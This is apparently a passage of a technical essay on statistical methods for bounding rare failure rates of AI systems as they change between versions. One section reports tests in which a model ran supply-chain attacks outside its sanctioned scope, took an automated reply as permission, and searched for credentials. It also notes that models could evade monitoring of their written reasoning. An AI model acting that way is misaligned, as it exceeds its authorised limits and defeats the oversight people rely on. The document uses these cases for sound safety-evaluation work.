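Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* that discounting by a constant factor at every step is the same as applying power priors recursively. They also describe two justifications for this form, both using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

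One justification treats discounting as a compromise between a posterior that ignores the old data and one that counts them in full. The power prior leads to the distribution with the smallest weighted average divergence from the two, with weights 1 − a and a. The other justification assumes that the rate's distribution can have moved only a limited distance since the last update. The least informative distribution within that distance has the power form. Choosing a discount factor therefore indirectly makes an assumption about how much the system may have changed.

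If the developer discounts the prior along with the data, the upper limit can come out too low. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) defines discounting as raising a whole density to a power, which reduces the weight of all accumulated information. In the IDM, this would make the imaginary observations fade too. After 300 clean trials with λ = 0.99 and s = 1, the imaginary failure would count as only 0.05 of a failure. The 95% upper limit would fall to about 0.3%, well below the 0.99% that the same trials give without discounting, so discounting evidence would make the developer more confident. Masegosa and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the discounted posterior by the original prior raised to the power 1 − λ, which restores the prior to full strength at every step.

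### The floor on claims

After n trials the discounted sample size is

N = 1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(n − 1) = (1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ).

As n grows, λ^n shrinks towards zero and N approaches 1/(1 − λ), but never exceeds it. With λ = 0.99, the limit is 100, because a total of 100 would lose 1%, or one trial, at each step and gain one new trial. Jøsang and Haller derive the same limit for the total weight of a seller's ratings.

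With s = 1 and no failures, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Because N cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ), this limit can never fall below 1 − 0.05^(1 − λ).

| Discount per trial (λ) | Largest possible N | Lowest possible 95% limit, s = 1 | Lowest possible 95% limit, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.95% | 4.61% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% |
| 0.99997 | about 33,300 | 0.0090% | 0.014% |

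With λ = 0.99, the upper limit is 3.10% after 300 trials without a failure. A million more such trials would lower it only to 2.95%. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the developer can't show this without discounting old trials more slowly.

To claim a rate below one in 10,000 with s = 1, the developer needs N to be about 30,000, which requires λ to be at least about 0.99997. With λ at 0.99997, reaching that N takes about 76,000 clean trials, compared with 30,000 without discounting. A trial also keeps 41% of its original weight after 30,000 more trials, so the developer can make the claim only if they can justify relying on results that old.

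Finite memory similarly limits how low a probability a program can track when probabilities change. Madani (2024), in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, designs predictors that estimate which item will come next in a stream. He sets the threshold at 0.01 or 0.001 in his experiments, but many harmful outputs are rarer than that.

### Discounting by version

Discounting per trial is poorly suited to software that changes only when someone updates it. If a developer runs 300 trials of the same version with λ = 0.99, the first trial has only 5% of its original weight by the end. It makes more sense to count every trial of the current version in full and discount only when the version changes.

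If the new version has x failures in n trials, the update is

X ← δX + x and N ← δN + n,

where δ is the discount per version. Trials of the previous version have weight δ, those of the version before it have weight δ², and so on. If every version gets n trials, N approaches n/(1 − δ), which matches the limit that Masegosa and colleagues give for data arriving in equal batches.

The developer from the first section had tested ten successive versions with 300 trials each and seen no failures. With s = 1, the 95% limits for the tenth version are as follows:

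| Discount per version (δ) | N after ten versions | 95% upper limit | Lowest possible limit at 300 trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discard old versions) | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.5 | 599 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.8 | 1,339 | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 1,954 | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 1 (pool everything) | 3,000 | 0.10% | none |

Here the developer can lower the floor by running more trials of each version. To keep claiming a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, the developer needs about 6,000 trials without a failure per version if δ = 0.8, and about 15,000 if δ = 0.5. The limits are reliable only if δ is well chosen, and an update that suddenly makes the system worse can leave the true rate above them.

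### What happens when testing stops

During a pause in testing, the interval widens if the weights decay by calendar time but stays the same if they decay per trial or per version. If the developer stops testing after 300 clean trials and multiplies the stored counts by 0.98 every day, the 95% limit with s = 1 rises from 0.99% to 1.8% after 30 days and 6.0% after 90 days. After a year, the discounted trial count N is about 0.2 and the limit is practically 100%.

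In Jøsang and Haller's system, the score of a seller who gets no new ratings drifts back to the base rate. The IDM has no single base rate, so without new observations its range of expected rates widens back towards the full range from 0 to 1, where it was before any testing.

Calendar decay seems too strong for a frozen model, because its weights don't change with time. It is more reasonable for a deployed system whose users or connected tools change without the developer noticing. Decay per trial is riskier when the developer updates the system during a pause in testing, because the old limit stands until someone runs a new test. Discounting by version handles that case if the developer applies δ at every update, including untested ones.

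A developer who keeps separate counts for different kinds of input can discount each count only when new results of that kind arrive. *Model Predictive HVAC Control with Online Occupancy Model* (2014) describes a similar approach for a heating and cooling system that learns how a building's occupancy changes. Its incremental method discounts old observations only while it trains, which preserves evidence about rarely observed changes for longer. If a developer discounted results on medical questions only when new medical questions arrived, a busy week of testing on programming questions would leave the medical evidence intact.

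### Widening the probabilities instead of the counts

"Discounting" has a different meaning in the theory of imprecise probabilities, where it refers to making a set of probabilities more imprecise. Serafín Moral studied how to do this and which rules any such method should satisfy. *Distortions of imprecise probabilities* (Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda, 2024) builds on his work. One method it examines subtracts a fixed amount from every lower probability, stopping at zero, except that the lower probability of an outcome that is certain stays at 1.

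After 300 clean trials with s = 1, the lower probability that the next conversation is harmless is 99.67%. Subtracting one percentage point to allow for a change in the system leaves 98.67%, so the upper probability of a failure rises from 0.33% to 1.33%. These allowances add up, so ten updates with an allowance of 0.1 points each also subtract one point in total.

This version of discounting is easier to interpret than using λ, because the developer specifies how far an update could have moved the failure probability. But it is hard to use for rare failures, because a change of just 0.01 percentage points is as large as the entire failure probability in a one-in-10,000 claim. The widened interval also no longer corresponds to a pair of counts, so the developer can't simply add the next result to it.

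### Two meanings of "effective sample size"

Reports that discount old data often give an "effective sample size", but the term has two meanings. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2023), which applies forgetting to models of sequences, uses it for the sum of the weights. That is N, and it approaches 1/(1 − λ). Survey statisticians often use a formula named after Leslie Kish, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For a long run of trials it gives

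[1/(1 − λ)]² ÷ [1/(1 − λ²)] = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.99, the weights sum to 100 and Kish's effective sample size is 199. This means that if the failure rate is constant, the weighted average varies by chance as much as an average of 199 equally weighted trials, because many old trials still contribute a little. The discounted posterior treats the same evidence as only 100 trials.

The discounted posterior is therefore wider than necessary when the failure rate hasn't changed. If the rate stays at 10%, the discounted average has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, but the posterior's is about 3.0, so a one-sided 95% upper limit is above the true rate about 99% of the time. With s = 1, the upper limit can't go below 2.95%, so it is always above a constant rate lower than that.

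Kish's figure assumes that every trial had the same failure rate. Using it in the IDM, with N = 199 and no failures, would lower the 95% limit from 2.95% to 1.49%. But if the developer believes the rate was constant, there is no reason to discount, and 300 trials without a failure give a limit of 0.99%. The extra width of the 2.95% limit allows for change, although it does not guarantee coverage when a change happens.

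Kish's figure does help to explain why discounting old data is better than keeping a small sample of them. Suppose 2,700 old trials contain one failure, and the developer wants them to count as 300. Keeping 300 at random gives an 11% chance of including the failure and an 89% chance of losing it. Giving all 2,700 a weight of 1/9 always leaves 0.11 of a failure, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky draw. Reznik shows that discounting predicts new data better than keeping a subset of the same effective size. For a single failure rate, the advantage approaches half a nat in total as the old dataset grows. (A nat is a unit of log-loss, the penalty −ln p for having given probability p to what then happened.)

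When the old and new rates are identical, it is best to pool all the data, so discounting makes predictions worse. By Reznik's large-sample formula, giving the old data half weight in that case adds about 0.1 nats to the total loss over all later predictions. This is small, but the effect is more visible for a developer who wants to prove a low rate, because halving N roughly doubles the upper limit after a test with no failures.

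### How an old failure fades

Suppose λ is 0.99 and N has reached 100 when a trial produces a harmful output. All later trials are clean. With s = 1, the estimates change as follows:

| Clean trials since the failure | Weight of the failure | Range of expected rates | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99% to 1.98% | 4.66% |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.49% to 1.48% | 3.84% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.36% to 1.35% | 3.61% |
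| 300 | 0.05 | 0.05% to 1.04% | 3.04% |
| No failure ever observed | 0 | 0% to 0.99% | 2.95% |

After 300 clean trials, the estimates are almost the same as if the failure had never happened. That is what the developer wants if an update fixed the problem. Cano, Gómez-Olmedo and Moral consider this kind of forgetting better suited to gradual changes than to abrupt ones (*A Bayesian Approach to Abrupt Concept Drift*, 2018), and a fix is often abrupt. More importantly, the failure's effect on the estimates fades just as fast when nobody has fixed anything.

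Discounting is particularly risky for rare harms. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials usually gets through 300 without a failure, so its discounted record usually shows almost no failures. The upper limit still covers the true rate, but the lower end of the interval no longer shows that the failure can occur. A developer watching the range of expected rates would see it fall over the trials after each failure and could mistake the effect of discounting for an improvement in the system.

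The developer should therefore keep a permanent list of every harmful output and the input that produced it, and rerun those inputs on each new version. These reruns should not count toward X and N, because the developer chose the inputs for having caused failures rather than drawing them from the operational profile.

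## How fast should old observations be forgotten?

A discount factor near 1 keeps more data, but it also makes the estimate lag behind a system whose failure rate is changing. Suppose the rate moves by at most Δ from one trial to the next. A trial k steps before the latest one then had a rate within kΔ of the current rate. After a long run of testing, that trial holds a share (1 − λ)λ^k of the total weight. Multiplying each share by kΔ and adding up gives the largest possible gap between the current rate and the expected value of the discounted average:

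Δ × (1 − λ) × (λ + 2λ² + 3λ³ + …) = Δλ/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.00001, the gap can reach 0.00099, or about 0.1 percentage points. That is small relative to a failure rate of 5%, but about ten times a rate of 0.01%. At such low levels, a rising rate cannot produce the whole gap, because earlier rates cannot be below zero. The discounted average can still have an expected value of 0.01% when the true rate has reached 0.048%.

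A smaller λ reduces the lag but leaves less data. With λ = 0.9 the gap is at most 0.009 percentage points, but N never exceeds 10, so the 95% upper limit (with s = 1) never falls below 26%.

### How much drift a claim can survive

The trade-off is easiest to see with a plain window, in which the developer counts the last W trials in full and ignores everything earlier. Suppose all W trials were clean and the current rate is θ. The trial k steps back had a rate of at least θ − kΔ, so the chance of a clean window is at most

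e^(−Wθ + ΔW(W − 1)/2).

Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

3/W + Δ(W − 1)/2.

The first term is the rule of three, and the second allows for drift within the window. For Δ = 0.00001 the limits are as follows:

| Clean trials in the window (W) | Rule of three | Allowance for drift | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00% | 0.05% | 3.05% |
| 300 | 1.00% | 0.15% | 1.15% |
| 775 | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.77% |
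| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.50% | 1.60% |

The limit is lowest, at √(6Δ), when W is about √(6/Δ). With this much drift, a developer using this formula can never claim a rate below 0.77%, and a window longer than √(6/Δ) makes the claim weaker.

By the same formula, a developer who wants to claim a failure rate of one in 10,000 needs 60,000 clean trials, and the rate may move by no more than 0.01 percentage points over all of them. No test of that size could detect such a small drift, so the developer has to assume a value for Δ based on knowledge of the system, such as how often its users or connected tools change.

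### Fixing the discount in advance

The simplest way to choose a discount is to fix it before testing and report the result for several values. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they use a trial in adults to support a small trial in children. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this literature and found 184 Bayesian methods, of which 20 used fixed weights and 164 adjusted the weights to how well the two sets of data agreed.

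Fixed weights have an advantage for safety claims because the developer cannot adjust them after seeing the results. A reader can also check how much a claim depends on them. Suppose 2,700 trials of earlier versions and 300 trials of the current one were all clean, and every old trial gets the same weight a. With s = 1, a claim that the rate is below 0.5% requires N to be at least 598, so each old trial must count for at least 0.11 of a new one. A claim that the rate is below 0.2% requires a weight of at least 0.44. Reporting this minimum weight seems more useful than reporting a single limit, since the reader can then judge whether the update was small enough to justify that weight.

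### Choosing the discount that predicts best

Reznik gives a formula for the weight that would best predict the new trials. The criterion is expected log-loss. For N₀ old trials and a model with d unknown parameters, the best weight is approximately

a* = d/(2N₀D + d).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per trial between the old and new distributions. A failure rate is a single parameter, so d = 1. If the old rate was θ₀ and the new rate is θ, then

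D = θ₀ ln(θ₀/θ) + (1 − θ₀) ln((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ)).

When the rates are equal, D is zero and a* is 1, so all the trials are pooled. When the rates differ, a* shrinks as the old dataset grows, and the total weight of the old trials never exceeds 1/(2D).

| Old rate | New rate | D (nats per trial) | Largest total weight of old trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.0823 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.00031 | 1,627 |
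| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0067 | 74 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00067 | 746 |

Ignoring a difference between old and new trials can cause a large loss. In Reznik's exact calculation for the first row, with 1,000 old trials and 4,096 new ones, full pooling lost 67 nats and the best discount lost about 3. An approximate discount is good enough, because doubling the best weight adds only about 0.15 nats to the loss.

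Reznik also shows that the developer doesn't need to keep reducing the weight a as new trials arrive. The new trials already dilute the old ones, so the best weight stays roughly constant. This supports discounting once at each update when the system is stable between updates. The result assumes a fixed difference between the old and new rates. Reznik notes that if the current rate is drifting, discounting recent data is also reasonable.

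The formula is at best a rough guide for rare failures, because it relies on a large-sample approximation that Reznik checked by exact calculation only for rates between 20% and 50%. In the last row of the table, 746 old trials at a rate of 0.01% would contain 0.07 failures on average, too few for the approximation to be reliable. The criterion also measures average predictive accuracy, which does not ensure that an upper limit covers the true rate. If a developer combined those 746 trials with 300 from the new version, the estimated rate would average 0.036%, about a third of the true new rate. That may be acceptable for prediction, but a safety claim needs more protection against underestimates.

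The developer also has to know D, which depends on the new rate that the test is meant to measure. Reznik suggests estimating D from the differences between several older datasets. But if ten earlier versions all had no failures in testing, the observed differences are zero and the estimate supports full pooling, even if the true rates varied between 0.01% and 0.1%.

Choosing the λ that would have predicted past tests best runs into the same problem. Suppose 3,000 trials are all clean, and each is predicted from the ones before it, starting from a uniform prior. The total log-loss is 8 nats without discounting, but about 34 nats with λ = 0.99, because discounting keeps the predicted failure rate at around 1%. On a clean record, the slowest forgetting considered therefore always scores best, whether or not the failure rate has changed.

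### Letting the data decide

Clinical statisticians use the term "dynamic borrowing" for methods that give old data more weight when they agree with the new data. The weight depends on agreement because using earlier results can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but can also bias the estimate and produce more false positives if the old and new data conflict (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026, *From priors to performance*).

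The normalised power prior is a standard method of this kind. The analyst treats the weight a as unknown, gives it a prior, and updates it along with the failure rate. Reznik cites two results. Pawel, Aust and Held proved in 2023 that the method always discounts old data. In 2026, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues proved for a broad class of regression models that, as data accumulate, the weight approaches zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not converge to 1 if they are fully compatible. Reznik thinks the weight is right to approach zero when the data differ, since the best weight also does so as the old dataset grows, but regards the failure to converge to 1 as a loss of information.

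Counts of zero show how little such a method can learn about a rare failure. Suppose again that 2,700 old trials and 300 new ones were clean. With a uniform initial prior for the failure rate, the old trials turn into the prior Beta(1, 1 + 2,700a). The probability of 300 clean new trials is then

(1 + 2,700a)/(301 + 2,700a).

This is 90% for a = 1 and 82% for a = 0.5, so the new data hardly distinguish between full weight and half weight. If every value of a was equally likely beforehand, the new data raise the average of a only from 0.50 to 0.56. Further clean trials of the new version would never raise that average above about two thirds.

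The weight falls slowly as failures appear. One failure in the 300 new trials lowers the average of a to 0.42, and three failures lower it to 0.17. But a new version with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials, and the method then gives the old trials slightly more weight than it did at the start.

Other forms of dynamic borrowing can give far more confident estimates, but for a bad reason. In *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding*, Mukherjee, Takeda and Wason (2026) present a method for cancer trials that run in several diseases at once. The method gives half its prior weight to a vague prior and half to a prior that includes discounted data from the other disease. They prove that the weight on the borrowed data approaches zero as the sample grows if the true rates differ.

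The same mixture behaves very differently in a small clean test when it is applied to the 2,700 old trials, each counted as half a trial. The probability of 300 clean trials is 82% under the prior with the old data and 0.3% under a uniform prior, so after the test the prior with the old data has 99.6% of the weight. The uniform prior loses weight because its mean failure rate is 50%, so the shift doesn't help determine whether the new rate is 0.01% or 0.5%.

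Wang and colleagues note that the amount of adaptation depends on the available data and the priors. When neither period has any failures, the priors almost entirely determine it. It is then more honest to use a fixed, published discount than one that appears data-driven, and dynamic borrowing is better reserved for failures common enough to appear in every round of tests.

### Intervals that widen when results conflict

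Statisticians use the term "prior-data conflict" when new results are very surprising under the prior. An ordinary Bayesian posterior often averages the prior and the data without widening the interval to reflect the conflict. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) gives an example with a prior worth eight observations and an expected success rate of 75%. If 12 of 16 new trials succeed, the posterior is Beta(18, 6), which agrees with the prior. If none succeed, the posterior is Beta(6, 18), which is just as narrow because it is the mirror image of the first.

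The plain IDM doesn't react either. Its range of expected rates has width s/(n + s), or s/(N + s) after discounting, whatever the outcomes were. With s = 1, the range is 0.1 percentage points wide after 1,000 trials, whether there were no failures or 100.

Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, explain that the missing reaction to prior-data conflict comes from fixing the prior strength. If the strength ranges over an interval instead, some priors in the set give estimates close to the new data and others give estimates close to the old expectation. These estimates are similar when the data agree with the prior and differ more when the two conflict.

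*Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter, 2013) illustrates this with a prior expected success rate of 40% to 70% and a prior strength of 1 to 5. Three successes in six trials give an updated range of 45% to 59%. Six successes in six trials give 73% to 96%, a range 1.7 times as wide.

The same model can be applied to a developer whose old tests suggest a failure rate between 0% and 0.1%. Suppose the developer is unsure how much these tests say about the new version, and values them at anywhere from 100 to 3,000 trials. After 300 trials of the new version, the ranges of expected rates are as follows:

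| Failures in 300 new trials | Strength fixed at 3,000 | Strength from 100 to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.09% | 0% to 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 0.12% | 0.03% to 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.09% to 0.18% | 0.09% to 0.78% |

After three failures, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3% with the fixed strength and 1.6% with the variable one. If the update raised the true rate to 1%, only the second limit would be high enough to include it. But a test with no failures gives the same range in both columns, so varying the strength doesn't widen the range when a worse version happens to pass.

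The model can also widen the interval on too little evidence. Walter objects that the widening starts as soon as the observed rate leaves the expected range, however few trials there were. In the table, one failure in 300 trials counts as a conflict, although a system with a true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one failure in 26% of such tests. Walter and Coolen propose a different set of priors that also narrows the interval when data and prior agree strongly. This narrowing seems unwise for rare failures, because a test with no failures is consistent with almost any low rate.

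Walter describes a more cautious alternative that runs two analyses, one with the old data and one without, and reports the lowest and highest answers. In its basic form, the highest expected rate after 300 clean new trials is 1/301, or 0.33%, even if there were 2,700 clean old trials. The old data can raise the upper end of the interval but never lower it. This protects the developer from relying on a version that no longer exists, but it also means that old data cannot reduce the number of new trials needed to reach a given upper limit.

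### Decay or a fresh start

A developer who knows when the system changed can start the count again instead of letting the old trials fade. Suppose an earlier version had a long clean record, the new version's trials are also clean, and s = 1. The table compares a fresh start with a discount of λ = 0.99 per trial:

| Trials since the change | 95% limit, fresh start | 95% limit, λ = 0.99 | Share of discounted weight from the old version |
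|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.95% | 90% |
| 69 | 4.2% | 2.95% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 2.95% | 5% |

For the first 100 trials after a change, smooth discounting gives a smaller upper limit than the fresh start, but only because it counts trials of a version that is no longer running. After that, the fresh start gives the smaller upper limit because it keeps every trial of the current version at full weight. Smooth discounting therefore makes the interval too narrow just after a change and wider than necessary later.

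The fresh start is better when the date of the change is known and the update may have altered the behavior being tested. Smooth discounting is useful for changes without a date, such as a slow shift in what users ask. The developer can combine the two by restarting at each major update and using a λ close to 1 between updates. For minor updates, the developer can instead apply a discount per version if there is reason to believe the two versions behave alike.

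### A guarantee for the next outcome

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to compute a range for the next outcome. If the data are exchangeable, a 90% range contains the next outcome with at least 90% probability, whatever the underlying distribution. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to changing data by giving each past observation a weight that the analyst fixes in advance. It also proves a bound on how far that probability can fall below 90%.

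The bound uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For independent observations with weights wᵢ, the loss of coverage is at most

2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of observation i and that of the next one. Old observations can therefore do little harm if their distributions are close to the current one or their weights are small. If the data are exchangeable, the weights cost no coverage at all, although they may make the ranges wider.

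Barber and colleagues bound the loss in two cases when weights shrink by a factor λ per observation. If the distribution drifts by at most ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − λ). If it changed abruptly k observations ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most λ^k. With λ = 0.99, the second bound is 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 after 300, which matches the declining weight of the old version in the table above.

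They also tested the method on 2.5 years of Australian electricity data, using λ = 0.99 and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with ranges about 7% wider. In simulations with two abrupt changes, weighting raised coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%.

More elaborate weights may add little. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) weights past errors by how closely their conditions resembled the present. It compares this with a simpler method that adjusts its confidence level after each hit or miss. An earlier version reported that the weighting gave ranges 28% narrower on electricity data and 42% narrower on weather data, but the difference was at most 0.43% once both methods used the same forecasts.

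These guarantees are useful for forecasts, but they give a developer little information about a rare failure rate. Suppose the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. With only two possible outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference between the rates, 0.009. Even if nearly all the weight is on old trials, the bound on the lost coverage is about 0.018, so a 95% guarantee for the next outcome would fall to no less than 93.2%, although failures had become ten times as common. Always predicting "harmless" would meet the 95% target throughout, because it would be right 99.9% of the time before the change and 99% after it.

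A stricter target does not solve the problem, because the bound adds the same allowance to whatever error rate the developer permits. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the increase can be substantial when the target is very low. If the developer permits the prediction to be wrong 0.1% of the time, the bound for this change allows it to be wrong up to 1.9% of the time, nineteen times the target.

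## What goes wrong when the system changes between versions?

Giving older trials less weight suits a system that changes gradually. But an update to a language model can change its failure rate abruptly, and trials of earlier versions cannot bound the size of that change. Using those trials after an update therefore requires a further assumption about how the update affected the failure rate.

Trials can be exchangeable within one version but not across versions. Statisticians call such data partially exchangeable.

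Suppose a developer has 3,000 clean trials from three versions and then sees two failures in 200 trials of a fourth. If all 3,200 trials were exchangeable, both failures would land in the last 200 only 0.4% of the time, so the developer has good reason to think the fourth version is different. But if the fourth version's trials are also clean, all 3,200 outcomes are the same, and the developer can't use them to test for a difference between versions, whatever the fourth version's true failure rate.

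A discount factor gives old trials the same weight whether the update raised or lowered the failure rate, so it doesn't describe how the versions differ. A developer who discounts a record with no failures, instead of discarding it, assumes that the update did not make the system much worse.

### How often the limit is wrong after a bad update

Suppose each of the three earlier versions had 1,000 clean trials, and the fourth has a true failure rate of 1% and gets 200 trials. The discounted sample size is

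N = 200 + 1,000 × (δ + δ² + δ³).

With s = 1, the nominal 95% upper limit performs as follows:

| Discount per version (δ) | N | 95% limit if the new test is clean | New failures needed for the limit to reach 1% | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.49% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 311 | 0.96% | 1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1,075 | 0.28% | 6 | 2% |
| 1 | 3,200 | 0.09% | 23 | practically 0% |

The fourth version averages two failures in 200 trials. It has none 13% of the time, which is how often the limit with δ = 0.1 is too low. With δ = 0.5, the limit is high enough only after six or more failures, which happens 1.6% of the time.

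Coverage also depends on how much the update raises the failure rate, so a small discount factor doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. If the update had raised the rate to 10%, the limit with δ = 0.1 would cover the true rate only 27% of the time. The old trials add the equivalent of 111 successes to the fourth version's record, which keep the limit low even when failures are common. Only δ = 0 gives at least 95% coverage for every possible new rate, because the limit is then the Clopper–Pearson limit for the new version alone. With δ = 0, the developer can't claim a rate below 1.49% from 200 trials.

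### What the set of priors leaves out

The IDM protects the developer against a wrong prior, but not against a wrong model of how the data arose. Whichever prior in its set is used, the calculation assumes that every trial had the same failure rate. If the developer pools the trials from all four versions and the last test has two failures, the range of expected rates with s = 1 is 0.06% to 0.09%. The most pessimistic prior adds only one imaginary failure, which has little effect when the data include 3,000 successes from other versions. The developer would need a prior strength of about s = 30 to raise the upper end to 1%.

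Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, distinguish two reasons for using a set of probabilities. Usually the set expresses ignorance about one fixed probability, and learning its value would remove the imprecision. In the model they study, the probability itself can differ from one observation to the next, so the overall frequency may never converge, and part of the data can have a different frequency from the whole. In the pooled record, for example, 0.06% of all trials failed, but 1% of the fourth version's trials did. The IDM's set of priors accounts for ignorance about a fixed probability, but not for the change in probability that an update causes.

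### How far rates have moved

Tests of recent models show large jumps in failure rates between versions. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. AISI had given OpenAI's models a simulated security test. Supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other programs depend on, were outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

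The two percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, though the true number of runs may be different. If it was 48, the absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 would have given a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the attack rate, and pooling its runs with Sol's would have given a limit of about 8%. Astra's observed rate was more than three times the pooled limit.

These rates apply only to the simulation. AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such activity, and it said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. But the comparison shows that the behaviour changed in kind as well as in frequency. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two earlier models never did, and it sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. AISI also warned that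 evaluators need to find failures that earlier models never showed, and counts from those models contain no information about such failures.

The same update seems to have lowered other failure rates. OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. OpenAI also compared the two models on a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehavior by Astra and 73 for Sol. If the tasks were independent, the Clopper–Pearson intervals are about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords, became more frequent. A developer who concluded from these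 results that Astra was safer in general would have been wrong about supply-chain attacks.

An update can also change the share of failures that a monitor catches. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so. If a new version is better at evading the monitor, a fall in the number of flags could reflect fewer failures or more missed ones.

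Capabilities can jump even further, including when the earlier version failed every trial. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked models to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If Sol had failed 12 runs, its success rate would have been estimated at below 22% with 95% confidence, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes put its rate above 78% at the same confidence level.

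The security company Irregular ran the same tests on Sol and Astra and found a less extreme change. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy tasks of one suite rose from 14% to 63%. Neither result measures harmful output in normal use, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Both results still matter for a developer whose old system was harmless partly because it wasn't capable of causing the harm.

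A system's failure rate can jump even without a new flagship model. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that tests scientific hypotheses and is meant to wrongly announce a discovery at most 10% of the time. When its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5, its estimated error rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%.

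Even a count of zero can depend on behavior that the next update changes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases. But two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, often refused to engage, and a model can't sabotage a task it refuses. If a later version refuses less often, the same test will put it in situations that the earlier version mostly avoided.

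### Changes the tester cannot see

A tester outside the company may not know that the system has changed. A provider can replace the model, its hidden instructions or its filters while the interface and the product name stay the same. The tester then unknowingly pools two versions, and the limit has the coverage it would have at δ = 1.

As a precaution, testers can record the most specific version name available and rerun a fixed set of ordinary prompts in every test session. If the share of refusals on 200 such prompts rises from 30% to 45%, the difference is about three standard errors, and the tester should start a new count. Steady results show only that common behavior has not changed much. A failure that happens once in 1,000 trials could become ten times as frequent without affecting them.

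### A belief that the new version is no worse

To use old evidence after an update, the developer needs an argument about the update. Engineers have the same problem when they replace a nuclear plant's protection system with one they believe is better. Regulators already accept such arguments. In the United States, for example, some medical devices qualify for simplified approval if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device on the market.

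In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much such a belief justifies. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst states a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the worst posterior value. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) traces the method to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. Unlike the IDM, which considers only beta distributions of one strength, conservative Bayesian inference allows priors of any shape, including ones that put all their probability on two values.

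For a replaced system, the analyst states two beliefs:

- The old system's failure rate is at most p, with probability 1 − α.
- The new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, with probability c.

If both beliefs are true, the new rate is at most p. They are false with probabilities α and 1 − c, and in the worst case they are never false together, so the probability that both are true is at least q = c − α. The beliefs put no limit on the new rate for the remaining probability, 1 − q.

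Littlewood and colleagues prove that when c is greater than α and the new system passes n trials without a failure, its expected failure rate is at most

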